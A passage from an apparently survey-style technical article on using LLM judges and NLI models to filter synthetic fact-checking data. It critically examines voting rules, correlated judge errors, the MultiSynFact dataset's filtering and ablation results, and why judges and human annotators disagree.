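Real pairs of filters fall somewhere between these cases, and developers can't tell where from the filters' separate error rates. They need to measure the second filter on claims that the first has already passed. In the case of shared errors, the NLI model would pass 83% of the bad claims it received (0.075 / 0.090), not 25%. With rates measured this way, the formulas for yield and purity hold whether or not the errors are independent.

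### Voting rules

Several judges can vote in different ways. The strictest rule lets any judge reject an item. Running filters in sequence keeps exactly the same items as this rule, as long as each filter must pass them, but costs less because the later filters have fewer items to check. It therefore makes sense to run the cheapest filter first. A majority rule is more lenient. These are the results for three judges who err independently, each with the error rates of the judge above:

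| Rule | Good passed | Bad passed | Yield | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 30% | 0.72 | 0.875 |
| Majority of three | 97% | 22% | 0.75 | 0.913 |
| Any of three may reject | 73% | 3% | 0.52 | 0.984 |

A majority vote lowers both error rates here, but only because each judge is right more than half the time on both good and bad claims. If each judge passed 75% of bad claims, a majority vote would pass 84%. Many real judges are that lenient. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges caught just 19.2% of the invalid Python comments.

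Jain and colleagues did better with a "minority veto", which rejects a comment when at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It caught 30.9% of invalid comments and passed 95.5% of valid ones. About 5.5% of the kept comments would still be invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would leave a smaller share, but it rejects many more valid comments. The threshold of four also came from human-labelled data, so the veto still requires labels.

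Missing verdicts complicate the choice of rule. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were unusable, mostly because of formatting faults. A rule that requires a certain number of "valid" votes counts each of these against the comment, whereas a veto ignores them. Repairing the data reduced the majority rule's largest error in estimating a generator's share of valid comments from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points, but hardly changed the veto's results.

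Developers who only need to estimate how many comments are valid can do so without voting. Jain and colleagues fitted the yield formula to all 14 generators and 14 judges at once, using human labels for five of the generators. Their largest error was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. But this method only estimates p for each generator, so it doesn't identify which comments to discard.

### How much a panel adds

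Panels of language models fall well short of independence. A standard formula expresses this as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 MNLI items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones.

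Agreement among judges is less reliable than it looks. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When all nine missed the right label, their most common error was calling something a contradiction when it wasn't. A unanimous panel could therefore let undecided claims into a set of refuted ones.

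Many of these items were ambiguous. At least 80% of people agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000, so some of the "errors" are labels that many people would accept. Ambiguity explains only part of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on those 179 items. Having the judges reason before answering gave a slightly worse result, at 1.9 votes.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

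Adding weaker judges increases independence but doesn't always improve the verdicts. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, which raised the number of effective votes to 3.8. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

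Studies also disagree on whether a panel beats its best member. In Kohli's tests, the panel won by 0.2 points on one NLI dataset and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges, found that the best panel of three gained only 0.06 points and that letting the judges debate lowered accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping data. Its panel beat every single judge, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

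Without labelled data, developers can't tell which judge is best, so a small panel reduces the risk of relying on a poor one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that two judges were enough to reduce bias and that using more than three added little. A few hundred human labels would probably help more than a fourth judge. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted sample to choose the voting rule, although on eight factuality datasets their selection method chose a plain majority every time.

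### A strict panel and a majority panel

In *CLAIMDB*, a fact-checking benchmark by Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026), any one judge can reject a claim. GPT-5 wrote the claims from question-and-answer pairs about large databases and labelled each as entailed, contradicted or lacking enough information. Three smaller models from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral then checked each claim against its question and answer. The team left out OpenAI's models as judges to avoid self-preference.

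Each judge answered yes/no questions about whether every claim's label was correct and whether the claim was self-contained. For claims that lacked enough information, it also checked whether the claim revealed details of the database's structure and whether its subcategory was right. One bad answer from one judge was enough to discard a claim, and judges were instructed to answer "no" when unsure.

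This gives a good claim 12 chances to fail, since three judges each answer four questions. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 1% per answer would remove 11% of good claims (1 − 0.99¹²). The panel in fact removed about 14% of all claims.

Theologitis and colleagues labelled 300 claims, using half to adjust the prompt and half to test it. The test half contained only four bad claims, and the panel caught all of them. This is encouraging, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 47% (the 95% lower confidence bound). The same labels suggest that only 2.7% of the claims were bad before filtering. If so, at least four fifths of the discarded claims were good. The team accepted this loss deliberately and still had plenty of claims left, more than 53,000.

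*Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote followed by an NLI model. The study tested whether language models prefer to cite English documents, so it needed statements with correct citations. OpenAI's o3 wrote short reports in which each sentence cited one document. Three other models each chose the document that best supported the sentence, and the sentence passed if at least two chose the cited one. Finally, a multilingual NLI model built on mDeBERTa, like Laurer's, checked whether the cited document entailed the sentence.

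The NLI model complements the judges because it can catch a document that is the best of several but doesn't support the sentence. The judges kept 90.35% of the sentences and the NLI model kept 96.12%, which left 792. If the 96.12% is a share of what the judges passed, the two stages together kept about 87%.

To check the result, Ki and colleagues had people rate how well the documents supported 60 sentences, half of which had passed both stages. Sentences that passed averaged 4.15 out of 5 and those that failed averaged 2.49, so the pipeline clearly detects a difference that people also see. However, the lower average suggests that many rejected sentences had at least partial support, and averages don't show how often the pipeline passes unsupported sentences or rejects supported ones. The raters were all English speakers, so the check doesn't cover the other languages in the study.

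A second check, which did cover nine languages, compared the pipeline with a single o3 judge. The two kept largely the same sentences, with an overlap score (F1) of 0.847. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two filters that each kept 87% of sentences at random would score about 0.87. The o3 judge was also grading sentences that o3 had written.

### Keeping the source and repairing failures

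A filter can compare a text with its source only if the pipeline has recorded which source that was. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, tested how much this record helps. They ran four filters, which they call gates, on FaithDial, a set of 3,507 dialogue replies labelled for faithfulness. One gate checked claims against the exact source and one against a passage found by search. A third gave a single overall score ("oracle holistic"), and the last scored general quality without seeing any source. These are the results with their largest judge, which has 35 billion parameters:

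| Gate | Faithful replies passed | Purity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact source | 64% | 0.588 | 0.614 |
| Overall score | 80% | 0.479 | 0.599 |
| Retrieved source | 62% | 0.566 | 0.590 |
| Quality only | 14% | 0.272 | 0.184 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one number, with 1 being a perfect score. Judges did only slightly better with the exact source than with a retrieved one, and the smallest judge did slightly worse. Still, recording the exact source takes almost no effort.

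The purity of 0.588 is low partly because few of the replies in FaithDial are faithful. Another judge in the study passed 98% of the faithful replies with a purity of 0.29, which is possible only if at most about 30% of all replies are faithful. If 70% of the candidates were good, the exact-source gate would reach a purity of at least 0.89 with the same error rates.

A judge using Lee and colleagues' checklist method with the exact source did better than this gate in the same study, reaching an F1 of 0.686. G-Eval passed nearly all the faithful replies but also so many unfaithful ones that its F1 was 0.489 with the largest judge. Part of this gap may come from the threshold, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 0.5 for both methods and a higher threshold might have suited G-Eval better.

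The quality-only gate does not work for checking faithfulness, and stronger judges made it worse. The smallest judge passed 45% of faithful replies and the largest 14%, apparently because stronger judges applied the quality criteria more strictly. Such a gate can still help find clumsy or unhelpful answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend both a source-based gate and a quality gate because they reject "largely disjoint" sets of items. They ran both gates on question-answer pairs that three sizes of the Qwen3 model had generated from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. The table shows, again for the largest judge, the share of pairs each gate rejected and the overlap expected by chance.

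| Generator | Source gate rejects | Quality gate rejects | Both reject | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 25.7% | 50.7% | 18.4% | 13.0% |
| 4 billion | 28.1% | 60.2% | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| 8 billion | 26.3% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 14.3% |

The overlap is larger than chance in every row. The quality gate rejected about 70% of what the source gate rejected, so calling the two sets of rejections "largely disjoint" is misleading. Most of the pairs rejected by only one gate were rejected by the quality gate, which was very strict. Overlap between rejected sets can't show whether two filters share errors, because two perfect filters would reject the same items.

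The study also tried to rescue rejected pairs. When a pair failed the source gate, the program generated the answer again at different temperatures, demanded stricter use of the source, or wrote a new question. When it failed the quality gate, the program rewrote the answer once to improve its weakest aspect. The alternative was plain retry, with up to five fresh answers to the original prompt. These are the shares of pairs that ended up in the kept set, using the smallest judge:

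| Generator | No second attempt | Plain retry | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 57.9% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| 4 billion | 57.8% | 73.6% | 85.8% |
| 8 billion | 57.8% | 72.2% | 88.5% |

Repair clearly increases yield, but its effect on purity is uncertain. The team planted faults in about 20% of the pairs and report that, for the largest generator, repair caught 89.3% of them, against 48.7% for plain retry. The 89.3% can't describe the final set, because rejecting that many planted faults would remove about 18% of all pairs, and the repair pipeline finally rejected only 11.5%. That figure is consistent with the share of pairs rejected before repair, whereas the 48.7% is consistent with the final set, so the two aren't comparable.

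Second attempts also tend to lower purity, because difficult sources need more of them. If only 30% of the claims generated from a source are good, the judge from the start of this section accepts claims with a purity of just 0.56. Repeated attempts add more of these claims to the dataset, so it may be safer to move on to another source.

Finally, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on the filtered data and scored its answers against reference answers with ROUGE. Using both gates raised the score from 0.523 to 0.539 for data from the smallest generator, but only from 0.558 to 0.561 and from 0.573 to 0.576 for the two larger ones. The team acknowledges that such small differences may be noise. Switching from the smallest generator to the largest without any filtering raised the score by 0.051, three times as much as the best filter did. Repair lowered the score for the largest generator's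 data to 0.559.

The generators, the judges and the model trained on their data all came from the Qwen family. The ranking of the gates might differ with other models, especially if judges are lenient towards text from their own family. FaithDial was also the only benchmark with human faithfulness labels.

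## A worked case: the MultiSynFact claims in three languages

The Berbice claims come from MultiSynFact, a dataset of English, Spanish and German claims that Chung and colleagues built with both kinds of filter. A language model graded each claim while writing it, and an NLI model then checked the claims that passed. The published counts show how many claims the NLI model removed from each class, but not how often those removals were correct.

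### From sentence to kept claim

The German sentence about the treaty of 1814 comes from a Wikipedia article on Berbice Dutch, a creole language once spoken in the colony. Chung and colleagues took eight sentences from each article, five at random from the page and three from its summary. Some were incomplete or unclear out of context, but the team accepted this because real claims are often incomplete or ambiguous. That reason is odd, since these sentences serve as evidence rather than claims.

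They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, each sentence and the article's title. The prompt for a falsified claim also sets a limit of under 30 words, restricts the model to information in the sentence and encourages comparisons such as "larger" or "faster". The model fills in a form with the claim (here, that the treaty gave Berbice back to the Netherlands), followed by its category and ratings.

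The title can confuse the model. Nothing in the sentence indicates that "Berbice-Niederländisch" is a language, which probably explains why the model wrote "Niederländisch-Berbice-Siedlungen" ("Dutch-Berbice settlements") in the undecidable claim about settlements.

The LLM filter keeps a refuting claim only if the model put it in C0 and rated both its overall quality and its self-containedness above 3 out of 5. The other ratings don't affect the decision. Next, Laurer's multilingual NLI model compares the claim with the sentence, and the claim stays only if the label is contradiction. Supporting claims need C1 and entailment, and not-info claims need C2 and neutral.

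The model's choice of category is weak evidence, because the model chooses while the request for a falsified claim is still in its prompt. Mistral-7B also did badly when Chung and colleagues tested it as a fact-checker on VitaminC. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built that dataset mainly from edits to Wikipedia, so a claim typically fits one version of a sentence but not the other. On 10,000 of its claim-sentence pairs, Mistral-7B had a macro-F1 of 0.450 in English and 0.389 in German translation. Random guessing would score about 0.31, and GPT-4o scored 0.759 and 0.714. Mistral-7B's own claims are probably easier to classify than these pairs, but it is still a doubtful choice of judge.

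### What the NLI filter removed

The LLM filter left about 3.8 million claims, and the NLI filter reduced them to about 2.2 million. It isn't clear how many claims Mistral-7B wrote, so nobody can calculate the LLM filter's yield from the published figures. Chung and colleagues mention 240,000 source sentences. One claim per class for each sentence would make 240,000 claims per class, but the English part alone had 572,612 not-info claims after the LLM filter. Either the model wrote several claims for many sentences, or there were more sentences.

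The NLI filter's yield follows directly from the counts:

| Class | English | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 264,460 of 469,582 (56%) | 253,285 of 397,184 (64%) | 214,651 of 357,069 (60%) |
| Refutes | 179,446 of 479,500 (37%) | 115,413 of 335,463 (34%) | 126,629 of 371,917 (34%) |
| Not-info | 451,317 of 572,612 (79%) | 331,570 of 420,054 (79%) | 338,754 of 439,919 (77%) |

The class matters far more than the language. Refuting claims account for 49% of everything that the NLI filter removed, and their loss changes the balance of the dataset:

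| Class | Share before NLI filtering | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | 32% | 32% |
| Refutes | 31% | 19% |
| Not-info | 37% | 49% |

Most of the imbalance arises during NLI filtering, since before that stage there were almost as many refuting claims as supporting ones, and English and German had slightly more refuting claims. Chung and colleagues instead attribute the imbalance to the difficulty of generating refuting claims. Balancing the classes would require discarding another 44% of the filtered data.

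### Why refuting claims fare worst

The most likely explanation is that many of the refuting claims don't contradict their source. The prompt's C0 covers any unsupported claim, so a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts can pass the LLM filter, and the NLI model then labels it neutral. The request for comparisons probably makes this worse. The Berbice sentence contains nothing to compare, so a comparative claim has to add something the source doesn't settle, such as the number of settlements.

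This is an inference, because Chung and colleagues don't report which labels the NLI model gave to the 765,000 refuting claims it rejected. Even a large share of neutral labels wouldn't prove it, since the model may also label real contradictions neutral.

The yield formula gives a rough idea of how much such failures could explain. AIDAM's retrained version of Laurer's model recognised 76% of refuted claims. If the filter passed 76% of real contradictions and nothing else, its overall yield of 35.5% on refuting claims would imply that 47% of those claims were real contradictions. If it also passed 10% of the others, the figure would be 39%. Most of the rejected claims could be good only if the NLI model performed much worse on MultiSynFact than AIDAM's version did on its own test. That is possible, because the two sets of claims are very different.

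The filter probably also rejects some good claims because the NLI model lacks context. Mistral-7B is given the article's title, but the NLI model apparently isn't. If only the title identifies the "it" in a sentence, a strict NLI model will label a self-contained claim neutral, just as it would after a longer source is split into sentences. This would affect supporting and refuting claims alike, so it helps explain why not-info claims survive best, but not the gap between the other two. Neutral is also the right label for a claim that has almost nothing to do with its source, so the high yield of not-info claims doesn't show that they are good. Putting the title in front of the premise would be an easy way to supply the missing context.

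Other projects have also ended up with too few contradictions. According to *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024), contradictions made up only 15% of WANLI, an earlier generated NLI dataset, although they were a third of the examples in its prompts. The 2024 project tuned its generator on balanced data and got 31% contradictions.

A simpler fix, adding examples to the prompt, may be enough. *Improving Sentence Embeddings with Automatic Generation of Training Data Using Few-shot Examples* (2024) used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model about the same size as Mistral-7B, to write hypotheses for Wikipedia sentences. With five examples in the prompt, an NLI classifier labelled the model's contradictions as contradictions about as often as it did hand-written ones. Chung and colleagues' prompts refer to "the examples below" but contain only a blank form.

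Another option is to write a supported claim first and then turn it into a false one. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for legal fact-checking, had a language model do this, and human checkers accepted 177 of 195 refuted claims, about the same share as for supported claims (353 of 384). For *When Verification Fails* (2026), one author checked generated claims that a scientific source was supposed to refute and accepted 84% to 87% of them, depending on the dataset. Most of the rejected claims were ambiguous. People made these judgments, so the rates aren't comparable with the NLI filter's 34% to 37%, but they cast doubt on the idea that refuting claims are inherently hard to generate.

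*CaseFacts* also found that its false claims were too long and full of conditions, which could have let a model recognise them without reading the evidence. A second prompt shortened them to match the supported claims. In MultiSynFact, the refuting claims are shorter than the others. They average 12 words in English, compared with 16 for supporting and 15 for not-info claims, and 10 words in German, compared with 13 and 12. The NLI filter can't correct this because it checks claims one at a time.

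### Scores that barely register the filter

Chung and colleagues report Mistral-7B's average ratings as whole numbers on four criteria for three classes of claim in three languages, and all 36 averages are the same before and after NLI filtering. English refuting claims, for example, average 5 for self-containedness, 1 for support, 4 for objectivity and 4 for quality in both versions of the dataset.

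Rounding could hide only a limited difference. Before NLI filtering, the average support rating for supporting claims rounded to 5, so it was at least 4.5. Even if every claim that the NLI filter kept had a perfect 5, the rejected ones must have averaged at least 3.6 in each language. Mistral-7B therefore gave high support ratings to many claims that the NLI filter rejected. For refuting claims, the support rating couldn't have helped much, because it doesn't separate contradicted claims from undecided ones.

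The self-containedness and quality averages are also partly circular. The LLM filter removes every claim rated 3 or lower on either measure, so the remaining claims must average at least 4. Chung and colleagues nevertheless cite the self-containedness scores as evidence that the claims are self-contained.

Filtering increases the word overlap between supporting claims and the source. Their average ROUGE-L score, based on the longest series of words two texts share in the same order, rises from 0.47 to 0.50 in English and Spanish and from 0.46 to 0.50 in German. The rejected supporting claims must have averaged roughly 0.40 to 0.43. The NLI filter thus tends to keep claims that stay close to the source's wording. Looser paraphrases may be wrong more often, or the NLI model may fail to recognise the correct ones.

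### The ablation on VitaminC

Chung and colleagues tested whether NLI filtering improves the models trained on the data by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the effect. They fine-tuned mDeBERTa-v3-base on VitaminC together with either version of MultiSynFact. They machine-translated VitaminC, which is in English, for the other two languages. The table also includes their scores for training on VitaminC alone. All scores are macro-F1.

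| Language | VitaminC alone | With claims from the LLM filter | With claims from both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.851 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Spanish | 0.819 | 0.818 | 0.825 |
| German | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.819 |

Without NLI filtering, adding the synthetic claims made practically no difference in Spanish and German. With filtering, they raised the scores by 0.006 in Spanish and 0.005 in German. In English, both the filtered and unfiltered claims led to slightly lower scores than using no synthetic data. Chung and colleagues conclude that NLI filtering is "beneficial for curating better-quality multilingual fact-checking datasets", but the differences between filtered and unfiltered claims, 0.007 in Spanish and 0.004 in German, are weak support for that conclusion.

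The MultiSynFact results include one score per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs. The VitaminC test set has about 55,000 pairs, so chance in the choice of test pairs should matter little. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because training the same model on the same data with a different random seed can change its score by a few thousandths. Three or more runs per setting would show whether the gains are real.

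NLI filtering also changes more than label quality. It presumably removes wrong labels, but it makes the synthetic data 41% smaller and changes the class balance. By Schuster and colleagues' counts, 50% of the test pairs are supported, 37% refuted and 13% undecided. The NLI filter moved MultiSynFact further from this balance, which may have hidden some of the filter's benefit. But the smaller set of synthetic claims may also have interfered less with learning from VitaminC. A random subset of the unfiltered claims, with the same size and class balance as the filtered set, would have isolated the effect of better labels.

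Even a solid gain might not carry over to other models, because the NLI filter and the trained model are both versions of mDeBERTa-v3-base. The filter keeps the claims that one version labels as requested, and these may be especially easy for another version to learn from. The same selection affects a separate test in which Chung and colleagues trained and tested on MultiSynFact. mDeBERTa-v3-base reached 0.946 in English, but Laurer's model, which served as the filter, would score 1.0 because it had already removed every claim it would get wrong.

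An effect was also unlikely to show up on VitaminC, because it already has plenty of training data. On X-Fact, a collection of real fact-checks with an average of only 1,784 examples per language, adding the filtered claims raised macro-F1 from 0.262 to 0.336 in Spanish and from 0.230 to 0.318 in German. These gains are more than ten times as large, but Chung and colleagues didn't repeat the test without NLI filtering, so we don't know how much the filter contributed. The gains also depend heavily on the setup. When the team trained on all 25 of X-Fact's languages together, the synthetic claims raised the Spanish score from 0.261 to 0.666 and left the German score at 0.356.

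### What ten claims per class can show

Two of the paper's authors rated ten claims per class for overall quality, grammar and the logical relation between claim and source, and also checked the labels. Every average score had to exceed 4 out of 5, and the final data came after five rounds of revision.

Stopping at the first good result makes the data look better than it is. Suppose bad claims get a 1 and good ones a 5. A sample of ten then averages above 4 if at most two claims are bad. A prompt that produces 30% bad claims would pass 38% of the time. Over five rounds, it would pass at least once 91% of the time, even if the revisions didn't improve it.

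Chung and colleagues also don't specify whether the sampled claims had passed the NLI filter. If every refuting claim the filter rejected was bad, about 65% of the refuting claims it received were bad, and a sample of ten from them would pass only about one time in 200. High ratings for a sample taken before filtering would therefore suggest that the filter rejects many good claims. If the sample was taken after filtering, its ratings don't measure the quality of the rejected claims.

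The paper doesn't report what share of the labels were wrong or how well the two raters agreed. Other projects have reported such figures from checks that were not much larger. For *CLIPPER* (2025), which generates claims about books, people checked 66 claims and found 83.3% free of errors (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 73% to 90%). In the check of 80 training pairs for *MiniCheck*, the automatic labels matched the authors' agreed labels in 80% of cases for one type of data and 78% for the other, while individual annotators matched them in 85% and 88%. Users can estimate from such figures how many errors to expect.

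A similar check of MultiSynFact would take little time. Labeling took about 100 seconds per pair in *MiniCheck*. At that pace, one person who reads all three languages could label 100 kept and 100 rejected refuting claims in each language in about 17 hours, which would be enough to tell whether the NLI filter mostly removes bad claims or good ones.

### Later use of the dataset

Chung and colleagues posted their paper in February 2025. No conference or journal version seems to have followed, and no other team seems to have published results from training on the dataset.

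In a brief discussion of MultiSynFact, *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) warns that synthetic data can create a "circular dependency", in which a fact-checker learns patterns in the generator's output instead of learning to compare claims with human-written sources. The paper wrongly describes MultiSynFact's evidence as synthetic too, when it consists of Wikipedia sentences. The warning still applies to the claims, whose length alone gives some information about the label.

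Shen and colleagues avoid generated text in their own dataset by using fixed rules to link facts from Wikidata, a public database, to Wikipedia passages. Human auditors checked 4,200 of these links across 316 languages. Based on those checks, Shen and colleagues estimate that 92.1% of all links are correct, and 88.3% in the group of languages with the sparsest Wikipedia data.

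## Where filters and human raters disagree

Developers usually measure a filter against human labels, but a filter can agree with those labels at a high rate and still catch almost nothing. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to check whether short descriptions matched the code a language model then wrote. To validate the judge, they asked 12 people to label 130 of the descriptions and ran a second judge on the same items. The people accepted 122 and rejected eight.

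| Judge | Agreement with people | Good items passed | Bad items caught | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.2% | 119 of 122 | 6 of 8 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 93.8% | 121 of 122 | 1 of 8 | 0.18 |

A judge that accepted everything would agree with people on 122 of the 130 items, the same number as GPT-5. Sen Sharma and colleagues correctly note that agreement stays above 90% in every comparison, but this hides the difference between the two judges. With only eight bad items, that difference could be due to chance (a paired test gives a p-value of at least 0.06). Descriptions of code are also quite unlike claims from Wikipedia, so these figures don't predict how well either judge would do on fact-checking data.

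The table also rests on the assumption that the human raters were right. When a judge rejects something that a person accepted, researchers usually count it as the judge's error, often wrongly.

### Causes of disagreement

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, collected sentences from generated summaries that humans labelled faithful but five LLM judges all rejected. The examples below come from their collection. The causes given for each disagreement are only the most plausible explanations, since nobody asked the annotators why they accepted these sentences.

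| Probable cause | Generated sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The judges are stricter about overstatement | A resolution passed with unanimous support | Reports only that "the ayes have it" |
| The annotator missed a local error | Refers to Resolution 20-0386 | Refers to Resolution 21-0386 |
| The annotator used background knowledge | PLS is a rare autosomal recessive disorder | Calls PLS autosomal recessive but not rare |
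| The criterion is vague | "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news" | A news article that doesn't contain this line |
| The sentence is ambiguous | There may be a battle over ownership of a catalog | Asks what will happen to the catalog |

Zhang and colleagues count all five as errors in the human labels. The wrong resolution number clearly is one, but the line about Manchester United is more doubtful because it makes no claim that a source could support. Annotation guidelines need to specify whether such leftovers from web pages count as faults. Whether the source supports the sentence about the catalog depends on what "may" means. Almost any source is compatible with a battle being possible, but this one doesn't support the claim that there are signs of a battle.

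Overstatement seems to be a common cause of disagreement, because people and models differ on when a claim goes too far beyond its evidence. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro made in answer to questions, each with a YouTube video as its evidence. Three LLM judges compared the claims with the videos' transcripts, titles, descriptions and upload dates. Depending on the subject area, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected 3.7% to 6.5% of the claims, while GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2% to 18.7%. GPT-5.2 labelled most of the claims it rejected "overstated", whereas the other two mostly chose "unverifiable", the label for details that are missing from the evidence.

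Two annotators then labelled separate samples of about 100 claims each. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to its stricter standard for overstatement. That is plausible, but GPT-5.2 rejected only five of the 55 claims that the second annotator had accepted. It agreed with the first annotator on 82.4% of claims and with the second on 94.1%, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The annotators probably differed in strictness too, or one sample was harder. On 49 claims that both labelled, the annotators agreed 87.8% of the time, so a judge that agrees with one of them 90% of the time does so about as often as another person would.

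For fact-checking data, the stricter standard is usually better. If a source reports that a drug may help some patients and the claim is that it helps patients, a "supports" label trains the fact-checker to ignore the difference.

An annotator's use of background knowledge is harder to detect. An annotator who knows that PLS is rare could accept the word "rare" without noticing that the source doesn't contain it. The annotator may also have overlooked the word, and the label would be the same in both cases. Asking annotators to copy the supporting words from the source would help, because someone who relied on memory would have nothing to copy.

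People and judges can also disagree because the judge has only part of the source. In a further test, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the video as well as the text for 997 claims, about half of which it had previously rejected. It accepted 62.6% of them, so roughly 125 claims that it had reasonably rejected based on the text were supported by the video. A filter that checks Wikipedia sentences without their article titles can make the same kind of mistake.

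### Do annotators check every sentence?

Under the conjunctive rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. But many benchmarks have only one human label per summary, so users can't tell whether the annotator checked each sentence. Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators accept summaries that are mostly right. They call this tendency "averaging bias" and devised an indirect test for it.

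An LLM judge labels each sentence of a summary as 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), and the program combines these labels in two ways. The minimum implements the conjunctive rule, because a single 0 makes it 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported one gets 0.67. The program then calculates how strongly each score correlates with the human labels across the benchmark. If people apply the conjunctive rule and the judge makes no mistakes, the minimum equals the human label and its correlation is 1, while the mean's correlation must be lower. If the mean correlates as well as the minimum, this suggests that people don't apply the rule.

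The judge's mistakes complicate this because they affect the minimum more than the mean. If the judge wrongly rejects one sentence of a fully supported three-sentence summary, the minimum falls from 1 to 0, but the mean falls only to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues prove that with strict human labels, the minimum still outperforms the mean if the judge's error rate per sentence is below a threshold that depends on summary length and the share of supported sentences. The table applies their formulas to an invented benchmark in which every summary has three sentences, 90% of sentences are supported, and the human labels follow the conjunctive rule perfectly.

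| Judge's error rate | Correlation of minimum | Correlation of mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The mean overtakes the minimum at an error rate between 8% and 9%. Above that rate, the test would show averaging bias even in people who don't have it.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test with five open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on four benchmarks. They labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark themselves to estimate the judges' error rates. The correlations below are for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B.

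| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean | Judges for which the mean wins | Judges' error rates | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 12–16% | 17.5% |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 14–29% | 32.2% |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 13–28% | none |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 10–24% | none |

"None" means that the minimum should win at any error rate below 50%. The human labels thus follow the mean about as well as they follow the minimum, or better, and every estimated error rate is below its threshold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the labels contain measurable averaging bias.

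These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the clearest results come from HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, which are both poor tests of how people label. HaluEval's summary labels don't come from annotators. It treats the reference summaries as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. The result may show that some of the references contain errors, but it can't show that annotators average.

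AggreFact-Other has human labels, but software split many of its texts badly. In the sample, 54% of the resulting "sentences" were fragments or otherwise unclear. Zhang and colleagues excluded these when estimating the judges' error rates, so those estimates rest on just 28 sentences. If a judge rejects a fragment, the minimum for the whole text still drops to 0, so bad splitting alone could explain why the mean does better than the minimum.

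On AggreFact-CNN, the error rates are below the 17.5% threshold but close to it. Zhang and colleagues state that the 95% confidence intervals also lie below the thresholds, but in their detailed figures the intervals for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN extend above 17.5%, with upper ends between 22% and 26%. On DiverSumm, whether the mean or the minimum does better depends on the judge. The mean does much better with OLMo-3-7B (0.29 against 0.15) and slightly better with two others, while the minimum does better by about 0.05 with the remaining two.

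Raters may have done a lot of averaging even if the minimum and the mean correlate about equally well with the labels. Zhang and colleagues simulated a benchmark like DiverSumm in which 40% of the labels came from raters who accepted any summary with at least half its sentences supported. Even with a perfect judge, the minimum and the mean correlated equally well with the labels.

The same pattern appears within single sentences. Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 summary sentences with human labels from two further datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, and had a language model split each into atomic claims, about five on average. The mean claim score beat the minimum for all five judges on both datasets, by 0.11 to 0.16 on TofuEval and 0.03 to 0.10 on MSumBench. Annotators had less to keep track of here because they labeled single sentences. But a judge with a 15% error rate per claim would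 wrongly reject at least one of five claims in 56% of fully supported sentences, and the team did not estimate the judges' error rates for this test.

### Errors that the labels miss

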